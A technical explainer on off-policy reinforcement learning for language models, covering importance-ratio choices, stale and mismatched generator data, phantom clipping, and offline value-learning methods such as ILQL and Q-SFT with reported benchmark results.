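The ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, so small changes compound. If the new policy makes each of 1,000 tokens 1% more likely, the ratio for the response is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If it makes each token 1% less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004. In a batch that mixes such responses, the one with the largest ratio gets nearly all the weight. The table shows four ways to define the ratio and the value each gives at token 100 in the first case.

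| Ratio | Formula at token t | Value at token 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Token | ρₜ | 1.01 |
| Prefix, or cumulative | ρ₁ × … × ρₜ | 2.7 |
| Whole response | ρ₁ × … × ρ_T | 21,000 |
| GSPO | (ρ₁ × … × ρ_T)^(1/T) | 1.01 |

PPO and GRPO use the token ratio, which varies little but leaves out how likely the new policy is to write the text before the token. In the two-token example, suppose again that the new policy writes A with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5, and D after A with probability 0.26 instead of 0.20. The token ratio for D is 1.3. But the new policy writes "A, D" with probability 0.104, compared with 0.1 before, so D's update should have a weight of 1.04. The prefix ratio gives this weight because it multiplies the token ratios for A and D (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

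*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) and *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (Lei, Cheng and Tao, 2026) both prove that the prefix ratio is the exact correction for each token's term in the policy gradient. Later tokens' ratios can be left out because they average to 1 under the behaviour policy. For token A, the whole-response ratio is 1.04 if D follows and 0.74 if C follows. Weighted by the old probabilities, these average 0.2 × 1.04 + 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.8, which is A's own ratio. Including the later ratios only adds variance. If token ratios vary independently with a variance of 0.001, the prefix ratio at token 100 has a variance of about 0.1, while the ratio for a whole 2,000-token response has a variance of about 6.4.

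The proofs assume advantages for the current policy, but both groups used GRPO's advantages in their experiments, and these reflect the old policy. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover the algorithms they ran.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, applies it to every token and clips the whole response at once. The mean is stable, but it no longer corrects for the change in probability, since a response that has become 21,000 times more likely can have a mean ratio of only 1.01. Lei and colleagues ran GSPO with a clipping interval of 0.998 to 1.002, so a response with that mean ratio and a positive advantage would lose its gradient. In practice, GSPO's ratio mainly limits how far the policy can move.

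Zhang and colleagues' method, CTPO, uses the prefix ratio. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum over tokens, and its typical size grows roughly with the square root of the token's position, so a fixed clip interval affects late tokens far more than early ones. With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, the clip removed up to 20% of late tokens and almost no early ones. CTPO's limits widen with position t, following e^(−0.025√t) and e^(0.05√t), which gives 0.78 to 1.65 at token 100. Its clip rate stayed at about 5–10% throughout the response.

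The tests of CTPO used competition maths problems, and the models could run Python code while solving them. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 51.4 with CTPO, 47.7 with GSPO and 43.2 with GRPO. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the averages were 58.8, 55.5 and 54.6. But when CTPO used fixed clipping limits, the larger model averaged 55.7, almost the same as with GSPO, so the exact ratio seems to help only when the limits suit it. Most of the gain from widening the limits came from one of the four benchmarks, AIME 2025.

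Lei and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. They deliberately trained on old data by storing each batch for n training steps, with 16 updates per step. Their method, MinPRO, avoids the long product by multiplying a token's ratio by the smallest ratio among the earlier tokens. If the new policy would probably not have written an earlier token, every token after it gets less weight. The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks for an 8-billion-parameter model. M2PO is an earlier method for stale data that masks tokens until the remaining ratios vary little.

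| Method | Fresh batches (n = 0) | n = 2 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57.8 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| GSPO | 59.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| CISPO | 58.7 | 56.8 | 56.6 |
| M2PO | 58.5 | 58.7 | 56.9 |
| MinPRO | 59.3 | 59.4 | 58.3 |

The methods hardly differ on fresh batches, so the choice of ratio matters mostly when data are old. MinPRO still scored 57.2 with n = 16, when the policy was at least 256 updates ahead of its data. At n = 4, the researchers replaced the minimum with other summaries of the prefix. The geometric mean scored 57.3, the arithmetic mean 54.0 and the exact product 52.7. They kept the clip limits fixed, a setting where CTPO also lost its advantage, so this isn't a fair test of the exact product with limits that widen. They picked each run's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported, which makes MinPRO's lead of 0.7 points over M2PO at n = 2 hard to interpret. GRPO's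 drop of more than 10 points is much too large for checkpoint selection to explain.

### When the generating model is out of date

In ordinary training, the trainer waits for the slowest response before it starts an update. Asynchronous systems avoid this wait by generating responses and updating the model at the same time on separate machines. The trainer's model can then be several updates ahead of the one that generated the responses.

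This creates a problem for standard PPO, because a single old policy serves both of the ratio's jobs: correcting for old data and anchoring the trust region. In 2022, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman, in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, pointed out that only the first job requires the behaviour policy. Any recent policy can do the second. Their decoupled objective for a token is

(π_anchor / μ) × min( r × Adv, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Adv ), where r = π / π_anchor.

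Here μ is the behaviour policy and π_anchor is usually the policy at the start of the current training step. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.20 when the old model generated it, 0.26 at the start of the step and 0.27 now. Standard PPO computes a ratio of 0.27 / 0.20 = 1.35, which is outside the clipping interval, so the token doesn't contribute to the update even though the current step has barely changed its probability. The decoupled version tests 0.27 / 0.26 = 1.04, which is inside the interval, so the token gets its full weight of 1.3 × 1.04 = 1.35.

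Hilton and colleagues tested this on 16 video games by training on delayed data. Using the recent policy for both the importance weights and the anchor made training very unstable even with short delays, because the weights were wrong. Using the behaviour policy for both slowed learning. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data were about eight rounds of collection old. With very old data, anchoring to the behaviour policy helped because it kept the trained policy closer to the one that collected the data.

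Computing π_anchor takes an extra pass through the model at every training step. Li, Wu and Shen (2026), in *A-3PO*, replace it with an interpolation between two numbers that the system already has:

log π_anchor = (1/d) log μ + (1 − 1/d) log π,

where d is the number of training steps between the two policies. The clip then tests (π/μ)^(1/d). With d = 4 and the usual interval, it takes effect only when π/μ rises above 1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07 or falls below 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. A-3PO therefore amounts to PPO with a clip interval that widens as data age. The drawback is that its anchor moves with the current policy, so it limits movement within a single step less strictly than a fixed anchor does.

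With an 8-billion-parameter model, A-3PO reached a test reward of 0.623 in 14.5 hours, and the version that recomputed the anchor reached 0.627 in 16.1 hours. The two also performed almost equally with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Synchronous training of the larger model took 26.2 hours and reached only 0.443. This low reward is strange, since synchronous training uses fresher data and leaves the decoupled objective nothing to correct. The experiment supports using A-3PO as a faster substitute for recomputing the anchor, but it doesn't explain why the synchronous run did so badly.

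Importance weights also stop working once the policies are too far apart. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on Countdown, the arithmetic task described earlier, while the generating model kept its initial parameters for all 40 steps. They tracked the effective sample size, the share of the batch that still contributes after weighting. Since the ratios average 1, this share equals 1 / E[ρ²], and a few tokens with large ratios can halve it. For example, if 4% of tokens have a ratio of 5.8 and the rest have a ratio of 0.8, the effective sample size is 0.51.

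In a 1.7-billion-parameter run, the effective sample size fell below one half at step 11, and the policy then began to drift from the one that fresh data would have produced. By step 30, the KL divergence between the two policies was 152 times the usual gap between separate runs on fresh data. Copying the trainer's weights to the generator whenever the effective sample size fell below one half prevented this drift. The threshold comes from one small model, but effective sample size is a much better signal than the age of the data alone, because large updates can make even recent data unusable.

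### When two programs disagree about the same model

Even with fresh data, the propensity can be wrong. Most systems generate text with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with different software. Computers round after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. The two programs can therefore give the same token different probabilities at identical weights, which researchers call training-inference mismatch. Storing the generator's weights at low precision makes the mismatch worse. So does a mixture-of-experts design, because each token passes through only a few of the model's sub-networks, or experts, and a tiny rounding difference can send it to a different expert.

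*Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a separate weight k = p/q, where q is the generator's probability for the token and p is the training software's probability for it at the same model weights. The clip uses π/p, which measures only changes to the policy itself. The objective has the same form as decoupled PPO, with p as the anchor.

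Weighting by the exact k gives the right average for each next-token choice, but k is very large for a few tokens. Truncated importance sampling replaces k with min(k, C). Masked importance sampling gives a token zero weight if k is too extreme. With a limit of 2, a token with k = 5 would get a weight of 2 under truncation and 0 under masking. Both methods reduce noise but introduce some bias.

Yu and colleagues argue that a fixed limit on k treats tokens unequally. They measure the disagreement between the two programs by ε, the difference between the log-odds that each gives the token, and show that

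k = p + (1 − p) e^ε.

With ε = 1, a token with p = 0.1 has k = 2.55, while a token with p = 0.99 has k = 1.02. The same disagreement thus exceeds a limit of 2 only for the unlikely token. In their measurements, the spread of ε hardly depended on how likely the token was, so they limit ε instead. Their calibrated importance sampling uses the weight

min( k, 1 + λ(1 − p) ),

with λ = 2.3 by default. The limit is 3.07 at p = 0.1 and 1.023 at p = 0.99. In practice, they don't let 1 − p fall below 0.005 in this formula, because the limit would otherwise cut off differences that are pure rounding error.

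They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems. The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks over three runs.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact k | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Truncated at 2 | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Masked (IcePop) | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| GSPO | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
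| Calibrated | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

Calibrated sampling scored highest on all three models, but it beat masking by less than a point each time, which is similar to the variation between runs. The ablations on the first model are more informative. Also raising the smallest weights reduced accuracy to 6.01, far below the untrained model's 28.93. Those weights belong to tokens to which the training software assigns a much lower probability than the generator does. They add almost no noise, so changing them gains little. Lowering the fixed limit from 2 to 1.13 reduced the average to 8.88, even though it truncated about the same share of tokens as the calibrated method.

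### Clipping that rounding error causes

Putting both kinds of difference into one clipped ratio can prevent a model from learning even a very simple task. In *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small model for writing short responses, so the best policy was to stop immediately. Some runs never learned to do this. The table shows how the result varied with the number formats used, FP32 and the much coarser BF16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits.

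| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Generator | Learning rate | Learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |

More precise arithmetic in the trainer made training worse when the generator didn't match it. Dirhoussi and colleagues attribute this to "phantom clipping", in which rounding alone pushes the ratio past its limit on some tokens, and PPO discards the update even though the token's probability has not really changed. The logarithm of the ratio is the sum of the real policy change and the gap caused by rounding differences between the trainer and the generator. An upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio allows this sum to reach only about 0.18, and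 the typical rounding gap was about 0.08.

The failure in the fifth row probably has a different cause, because the arithmetic matches. In BF16, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1, so rounding erases updates that are much smaller than the weight. Keeping the stored weights in FP32 avoids this.

Using the separate weight k is another way to prevent phantom clipping. If the training software recomputes the old probabilities, both probabilities in the clipped ratio come from the same program, so every ratio starts at 1. The rounding gap then affects only k. This is the main benefit of recomputing the old probabilities, which some systems skip to save time.

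### Fixed error or runaway training

The two sources of error can need different corrections, as Li and colleagues found by separating them. They split the logarithm of π/q into two parts:

log(π/q) = log(π/p) + log(p/q).

The first part is the policy lag, which comes from updates made since the generator last received new weights. The second is the numerical gap. When the generator stored its weights in an 8-bit format, the numerical gap stayed near 0.02 per token throughout training. When the generator was outdated, the numerical gap stayed below 0.001, while the policy lag grew a hundredfold.

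Score centering, one of the corrections tested, subtracts from each token's gradient the average gradient for tokens sampled from the generator at that point. This removes an update that would occur even if every possible next token were equally good. The table shows the share of test problems that a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved after 40 training steps. The model solved 8.2% before training and 46.5% after training with fresh data and matching precision.

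| Correction | Low-precision generator | Outdated generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to a feedback loop. The numerical gap biases each update by about the same amount, so centering can remove most of the damage. With an outdated generator, a biased update increases the lag, which increases the bias of the next update. Importance weights interrupt this loop, at least until the effective sample size gets too small. PPO without any weight for the outdated generator solved none of the test problems, which matches what Hilton and colleagues saw in video games.

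Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Precision* that the numerical gap between the two programs can grow during training rather than staying fixed, because training can move the weights to regions where the model amplifies rounding differences. They used each batch for a single update, so there was no policy lag, but a 4-billion-parameter model still collapsed after about 300 steps. The gap and the gradients grew at the same time. Lowering the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0000001 kept the gap small.

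Their remedy is a learning-rate schedule. In both models they tested, the average response suddenly grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more, well before the collapse. They start halving the learning rate at about 1.8 times the step of this surge, and continue at regular intervals until the rate reaches a tenth of its starting value. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps kept training stable, but an interval of 250 only delayed the collapse. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the surge came near step 90 and an interval of 160 worked best.

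The factor of 1.8 comes from only two models of the same family, so it is a starting point for tuning. The evidence that the gap can grow is stronger, and it is consistent with the results of Li and colleagues, whose runs stopped after 40 steps. Importance weights are still useful, because token-level truncation at 2 prevented the collapse without the schedule, and adding the schedule gave higher accuracy than truncation alone. Most of the other importance-sampling corrections tested, including masking, failed. Switching to FP16, which has finer rounding than BF16, also failed.

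A lower learning rate prevented the collapse in these runs, where the model had learned for hundreds of steps before its updates became too noisy. A higher learning rate fixed the runs with phantom clipping, where the model had not started to learn, because larger updates overcame the rounding errors. A developer therefore needs to know which failure has occurred before changing the learning rate.

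### Logged text with no recorded probabilities

Human writing has no token probabilities to record, so a developer who trains on it must estimate them, use a method that doesn't need them, or leave out the ratio's correction. Token-level Q-learning can avoid the ratio. *Leftover Lunch* (2023) introduced Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL), which keeps the ratio and estimates the probabilities in its denominator.

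A-LoL first trains a reference policy to imitate the logged responses. This fitted model stands in for the unknown source. The derivation treats the whole response as one action. Starting from the gradient of the expected score, it multiplies and divides by the reference policy's probability to get

∇J = E[ R(x, y) × ( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) × ∇ log π(y | x) ],

where the average runs over responses from the reference policy. The method then makes its key approximation and uses the logged responses in place of samples from the reference policy.

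Four changes make this practical:

- A small network on top of the frozen reference policy predicts the score that the policy would get on a prompt. A-LoL subtracts this prediction from the logged response's score to get an advantage.
- It discards every response with a negative advantage.
- It samples the remaining responses more often if their advantages are larger.
- It clips the importance weight to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, because the unclipped weight made training unstable.

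Unlike PPO's clip, this one limits the weight on a response's gradient but never removes the gradient. It also hides errors in the estimated propensities. If the fitted model is off by 1% per token in the same direction, the ratio for a 45-token response is off by a factor of about 1.6, and the error for a long reasoning trace would be enormous.

A more basic limit is that the ratio only measures how far the policy has moved from the fitted reference model since training began. The policy starts as a copy of that model, so every ratio starts at 1, however badly the model represents the people who wrote the text. The ratio therefore works more like a trust region than a full correction for an unknown source.

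Discarding poor responses changes the objective too. In the two-token example, A-LoL would drop every "A, C" and keep every "A, D", so A would always lead to a score of 1 in the remaining data. This helps if the policy also learns to write D after A, but the data no longer include the failures that make A a risky choice for the current policy.

*Leftover Lunch* compared four ways of treating the weight. The assistant experiment used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and dialogue data about helpful and harmless behaviour. A 52-billion-parameter model had written the responses in that data, so their true probabilities had once existed, but A-LoL used the fitted model's probabilities instead. The Reddit experiments trained a smaller model on either upvoted or downvoted replies and added up five scores, each between 0 and 1.

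| Importance weight | Assistant reward | Reddit, upvoted | Reddit, downvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| One per response | 57.3 | 3.15 | 3.14 |
| One per token | 57.6 | 3.28 | 3.18 |
| None, but with a KL penalty | 57.9 | 3.18 | 3.18 |

The per-token version, which the paper confusingly calls "A-LoL sequence", clips each token's ratio separately but gives all tokens the same advantage.

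The assistant figures are averages of three runs with standard deviations between 0.3 and 0.6, so the differences among the last three rows mean little. Compared with using the whole-response weight, leaving out the weight lowered the score by about a point on the assistant task and almost not at all on Reddit. Imitating the preferred responses without any rewards scored 51.9, so most of A-LoL's gain came from choosing and weighting responses by their advantages. The per-token weight did best overall. It produced the most varied responses in both experiments, and GPT-4 judged its assistant answers more helpful than the dataset's preferred responses 54.7% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the KL version, which had the highest reward.

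The paper also tests the estimated propensities more directly. With raw rewards in place of advantages, the assistant model scored 54.8 with no weight, 54.5 with a method that treats the unknown propensity as a constant, and 55.1 with the fitted model's probabilities. These differences are within the noise. An exact correction requires known propensities, but these experiments give little reason to avoid logged text just because nobody recorded its propensities. However, the responses averaged only about 40 tokens, so the results may not hold for much longer text.

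### What to record and how to diagnose a fault

For each token, the generator should save the token's identifier, the version of the weights that produced it and the probability it was sampled with. The trainer should add the probability it computes for the same token with the same weights. These records are enough to separate the policy lag from the numerical gap. If the generator can receive new weights during a response, it has to store the version for each token.

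Sampling settings can make the saved probability wrong. For example, many systems sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. If those tokens add up to 0.9, a token with a model probability of 0.45 is drawn with probability 0.5, so the generator should save 0.5. Converting the response to text and back can also split it into different tokens, so the generator should pass the token identifiers directly. If the system drops long or low-scoring responses before training, the data no longer match the generator's distribution, and token ratios can't correct the mismatch.

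| Symptom | Likely fault | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| The clip removes tokens on the first update of a fresh batch | The ratio mixes probabilities from two programs | Recompute the old probabilities in the trainer, or match the number formats |
| The numerical gap is steady, but the lag grows with each update | The generator's weights are out of date | Send it new weights more often |
| The effective sample size falls below one half | The policies are too far apart for importance weights | Update the generator before training further |
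| A few tokens in a mixture-of-experts model have huge ratios at equal weights | The programs chose different experts | Make the trainer reuse the generator's choices |
| The numerical gap and gradient size rise together after responses become longer | Updates have become too noisy | Lower the learning rate |
| The clip rate rises steadily along the response | A prefix ratio has fixed limits | Widen the limits with position |

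Li and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the stored responses can be low even when the new policy has collapsed. The old policy wrote those responses, so they may contain none of the strange text that the new policy now writes. It's therefore worth generating some fresh responses at regular intervals and checking their scores as well.

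## Learning token values from logged text

A developer with scored, logged text can avoid importance ratios by fitting a Q-function to that text and favouring the tokens with the highest predicted scores. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* introduced Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) in 2022, and most later work of this kind on transformers builds on it.

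### The Bellman backup and unseen tokens

Q-learning updates a token's value from the values of the tokens that can follow it, by moving Q(s, a) towards

r + max over a′ of Q(s·a, a′).

This is the Bellman backup. Before the end of a response, r is zero, so the target is the value of the best next token. In the two-token example, the backup gives A the value of D, which is 1. A final score moves back only one token per backup, which is slow for long responses.

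Taking the maximum over next-token Q-values can overestimate them when the data are fixed. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the network outputs a Q-value for each, but the log contains only a few of those tokens at any point, so the other Q-values are guesses. Suppose every next token has a true value of 0.5, and the guesses have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 50,000 guesses will then be about 0.9. The backup copies this number to the previous token, where another maximum can inflate it further.

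A model that generates its own training text would eventually try an overvalued token, get a poor score and correct its estimate. *Reward Generation via Large Vision-Language Model in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a learner with a fixed dataset can't do this, so its policy can exploit the errors. A partial remedy is to take the maximum only over tokens that the behaviour policy might have written, but the developer then has to decide which tokens those are.

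### How ILQL learns values

ILQL never takes the maximum. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the logged text by ordinary next-token prediction. This is the behaviour model, which plays no part in training the values.
2. Add three small output networks, or heads, to a second copy of the language model. Two Q heads each output a number for every token in the vocabulary, and a V head outputs one number for the text so far.
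3. Keep a third network, the target network, whose weights move 0.5% of the way towards the value network's weights at each update. Let Q̂ be the lower of its two Q predictions, which counteracts overestimates.
4. Train each Q head to minimise ( r + γV(s·a) − Q(s, a) )² on the recorded tokens.
5. Train V to minimise |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q̂(s, a) − V(s) and 1(u < 0) is 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. This is expectile regression, and τ is the expectile.
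6. Add a cross-entropy term that treats the Q-values as if they were a language model's raw outputs and raises the recorded token relative to all others.

With τ = 0.5, step 5 fits V to the average value of the recorded tokens. With τ = 0.9, an error counts nine times as much when V is too low as when it is too high, so V moves towards the values of the best recorded tokens. Steps 4 and 5 look up Q-values only for tokens in the data, so an inaccurate Q-value for an unseen token can't enter the backup.

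Q and V need separate losses because scores and other speakers' replies can be partly random. Q's loss averages over that randomness, and V's loss then gives more weight to the better choices. Fitting an expectile directly to the raw scores would overvalue decisions that turned out well by luck.

The cross-entropy term pushes down the Q-values of tokens that steps 4 and 5 never trained. This matters because the software looks up Q-values for the whole vocabulary when generating text. The ILQL experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 1, so a score 100 tokens away kept 37% of its value.

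### The expectile in the two-token example

After A, the log contains D 20% of the time, with a score of 1, and C 80% of the time, with a score of 0. The expectile v is the point where the weighted errors balance:

τ × 0.2 × (1 − v) = (1 − τ) × 0.8 × v.

For τ = 0.9, the equation becomes 0.18 × (1 − v) = 0.08v, so v = 0.69. After B, every score is 0.5, so the expectile is 0.5 for any τ, and the preference between A and B switches at τ = 0.8.

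To generate text, ILQL adds the advantage, times a multiplier η, to the behaviour model's log-probabilities and rescales the result:

π(a | s) ∝ μ̂(a | s) × exp( η ( Q(s, a) − V(s) ) ),

where μ̂ is the behaviour model. V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it cancels in the rescaling and only Q affects the choice. A higher multiplier corresponds to a lower KL penalty against the behaviour model. The table shows the expected score of the resulting policy, assuming exact values and γ = 1. The logged responses average 0.35.

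| Expectile | Value of A | Value of B | Expected score, η = 4 | Expected score, η = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The values in the first row describe the policy that wrote the log, so acting on them improves that policy only once and favours B. With a higher multiplier, the new policy makes this mistake more consistently. With a high expectile, the value of A reflects a better choice of second token. In a longer response, this applies at every later token, so the method can improve many choices together.

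The expectile still depends on how often the log contains the good continuation. When scores are 0 or 1, it multiplies the odds of success by τ / (1 − τ), which is 9 for τ = 0.9. If D followed A only 1% of the time, the value of A would be 0.08 and B would still look better. Raising τ further helps, but it makes V depend on a few rare tokens, so any overestimate of their values has more influence.

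### Results on Wordle, dialogue and Reddit

All the ILQL experiments used GPT-2 small (roughly 120 million parameters), and the Wordle models started from random weights. The most informative baseline is "single-step" learning, which is ILQL with an expectile of 0.5. The other baselines are fine-tuning on all the data and fine-tuning on only the highest-scoring part.

In Wordle, the agent has six attempts to guess a five-letter word and loses a point for each wrong guess. One dataset was built to reproduce the problem with A and B. Strong games made up 9% of it, and another 45.5% opened with the same strong words but repeated them until the game was lost. The rest were mediocre throughout. ILQL usually valued the strong opening above the mediocre one, and single-step learning did the reverse.

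The second dataset came from 214,930 games that people had posted on Twitter. ILQL scored −2.13, single-step learning −2.23, filtered fine-tuning −2.38 and ordinary fine-tuning −2.61. These scores are from each method's best setting, and ILQL had three times as many settings to choose from as single-step learning. Across all the settings that used the behaviour model, ILQL averaged −2.23 and single-step learning −2.24. The human games are therefore weak evidence that looking several steps ahead helps.

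The visual dialogue task gave clearer results. An agent asks questions about an image it can't see, and loses a point per turn until a separate model can identify the image from the conversation. In two harder versions, the agent also loses two points whenever a question gets a "yes" or "no". The stricter of the two extends this penalty to a longer list of uninformative replies.

| Method | Standard | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
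|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

The logged conversations were already nearly optimal for the standard reward, so no method improved much on imitation. Learning values helped a great deal in the two harder versions, which changed the reward. In both, single-step learning accounted for about 90% of ILQL's gain over fine-tuning, and the higher expectile accounted for the rest.

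The Reddit experiments used 4 million comments as training data, with one reward for avoiding toxic language and another for getting upvotes. ILQL scored a perfect 0 on toxicity, compared with −0.74 for fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. On upvotes, as scored by a classifier, it got 9.83 out of 10, compared with 7.06 for filtered fine-tuning.

Those scores came from text with almost no variety. At the highest multiplier, the entropy of a whole comment was 2.0 nats for the toxicity model and 0.18 for the upvote model, compared with 138 and 128 for ordinary fine-tuning. An entropy of 0.18 means the model writes nearly the same comment every time. High-multiplier outputs include "yes" and "lol".

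It is fairer to compare models at equal variety. With a multiplier of 8, the toxicity model had an entropy of 79 nats, about the same as filtered fine-tuning's 81, and scored −0.12 against −0.74, which is a real improvement. No setting gave the upvote model a clear improvement at similar entropy. It needed a multiplier of 4 to clearly beat filtered fine-tuning, and its entropy was then only 8 nats, against filtered fine-tuning's 101.

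### What the ablations show

Tests of ILQL's individual parts also used the yes/no version of visual dialogue. Replacing the expectile with a maximum over the whole vocabulary lowered the best score from −5.57 to −7.32, even with the cross-entropy term in place, and the worst setting scored −12.92. This is the most direct evidence that taking a maximum that includes unseen tokens hurts performance.

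A method that learned values for whole utterances instead of tokens scored −5.89. It took 22 seconds per dialogue, compared with 5 seconds for ILQL, because it had to generate several complete candidates and rank them. CHAI, an earlier utterance-level method, matched ILQL's best score but took 12 seconds per dialogue, and its results varied more with its settings.

The original implicit Q-learning method, on which ILQL is based, trains a separate policy on the logged tokens by advantage-weighted regression, which weights each token's log-likelihood by exp(η × advantage). With ILQL's best value function, advantage-weighted regression scored −5.96 at η = 4, but −11.75 at η = 8 and −12.11 at η = 16, both worse than plain fine-tuning. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* suggests that the weights made the gradients too noisy. At η = 8, a token with an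 advantage of 1 gets a weight of about 3,000, and a token with an advantage of −1 gets 0.0003, so a few tokens can dominate a batch. ILQL applies the same exponential only when generating text, where it changes the probabilities at one position and isn't used for training, so a developer can try another η without retraining.

### Q-SFT stores values as probabilities

ILQL's value heads start from random weights, although the language model already contains useful predictions about the next token. Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024), in *Q-SFT*, proposed learning the values in the model's own token probabilities, with no new heads. Ordinary fine-tuning pulls the probability p(a | s) towards the token's frequency in the data. Q-SFT gives each recorded token a weight w between 0 and 1 and spreads the remaining 1 − w evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Training maximises

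w log p(a | s) + (1 − w) × ( average of log p(b | s) over all other tokens b ).

The probability then settles near the token's frequency times w. If w is the token's value, dividing p by the behaviour model's probability approximately recovers that value, so the next backup can use it:

w = r + γ × max over a′ of p̄(a′ | s·a) / μ̂(a′ | s·a),

where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model. The rewards have to be scaled so that no response can earn more than 1 in total.

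In the two-token example, D follows A with frequency 0.2 and has a weight of 1, so p(D | A) is about 0.2. Dividing that by the frequency gives 1, which becomes the weight for A. The same calculation gives B a weight of 0.5. Q-SFT therefore ranks A first, as taking the true maximum would.

Dividing by a probability can also bring back inflated values. C has a weight of 0, so the loss spreads its 80% share over about 50,000 other tokens, giving each a probability of 0.000016. If the behaviour model gives one of those tokens a probability of 0.000001, the ratio is 16, although no response scores above 1. Hong and colleagues prove that, for tokens of non-negligible value, p lies between μQ\* and Q\*, where μ is the behaviour model's probability and Q\* is the value under the best continuation. The lower bound implies that p / μ, the ratio used in the backup, is never less than Q\*, so it tends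 to overestimate. Capping the ratio at 1, or ignoring very unlikely tokens, would be a sensible precaution.

To generate text, Q-SFT multiplies the behaviour model's probability for each token by exp(η × p). This gives rare tokens a smaller boost, because p is small when the token was rare in the log. With η = 1, which Hong and colleagues used on three of their five language and vision tasks, the probability of D after A rises only from 0.20 to 0.23.

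They tested Q-SFT mainly on GPT-2 medium, with 345 million parameters. In the games, higher scores are better.

| Method | Chess | Wordle | Twenty Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.11 | −3.81 | −17.3 |
| ILQL | 0.09 | −2.08 | −14.2 |
| Q-SFT | 0.15 | −2.11 | −13.1 |

The chess and Wordle models started from random weights, so only Twenty Questions tests the claim that Q-SFT makes better use of pre-training. In a test on that game with a tenth of the data, Q-SFT's lead over ILQL was larger with GPT-2 models two and five times the size. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Q-SFT scored 0.63, compared with 0.55 for fine-tuning and 0.57 for an offline version of ArCHer, another value-based method.

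The largest language-based test used LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model, on household tasks. Q-SFT succeeded 22% of the time on average across six types of task, compared with 14% for fine-tuning and 10% for ILQL. Each figure comes from 100 evaluations without reported error bars, but the gap between Q-SFT and ILQL is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance. The test also shows that ILQL can do worse than plain fine-tuning when it has to train new heads on a large model.

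### Later tests and larger models

*LMRL Gym* (2023) compared ILQL with Monte Carlo regression, which fits each token's value directly to the final outcome, without backups. Its models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. In the table, a score of 50 is the average of the logged data and 100 is the maximum. PPO could also collect new data during training.

| Task | ILQL | Monte Carlo | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
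| Maze, position visible | 99.9 | 75.0 | 79.7 |
| Maze, position hidden | 76.3 | 52.4 | 42.4 |
| Wordle | 97.7 | 94.9 | 84.2 |
| Chess endgames | 45.8 | 50.2 | 77.5 |
| Twenty Questions | 82.9 | 87.1 | 72.9 |
| Guess My City | 75.0 | 88.0 | 49.9 |
| Car Dealer | 46.3 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

ILQL won clearly in the mazes, where many routes pass through the same position and the best route can combine the first half of one logged attempt with the second half of another. It lost to the simpler method in all three conversational tasks.

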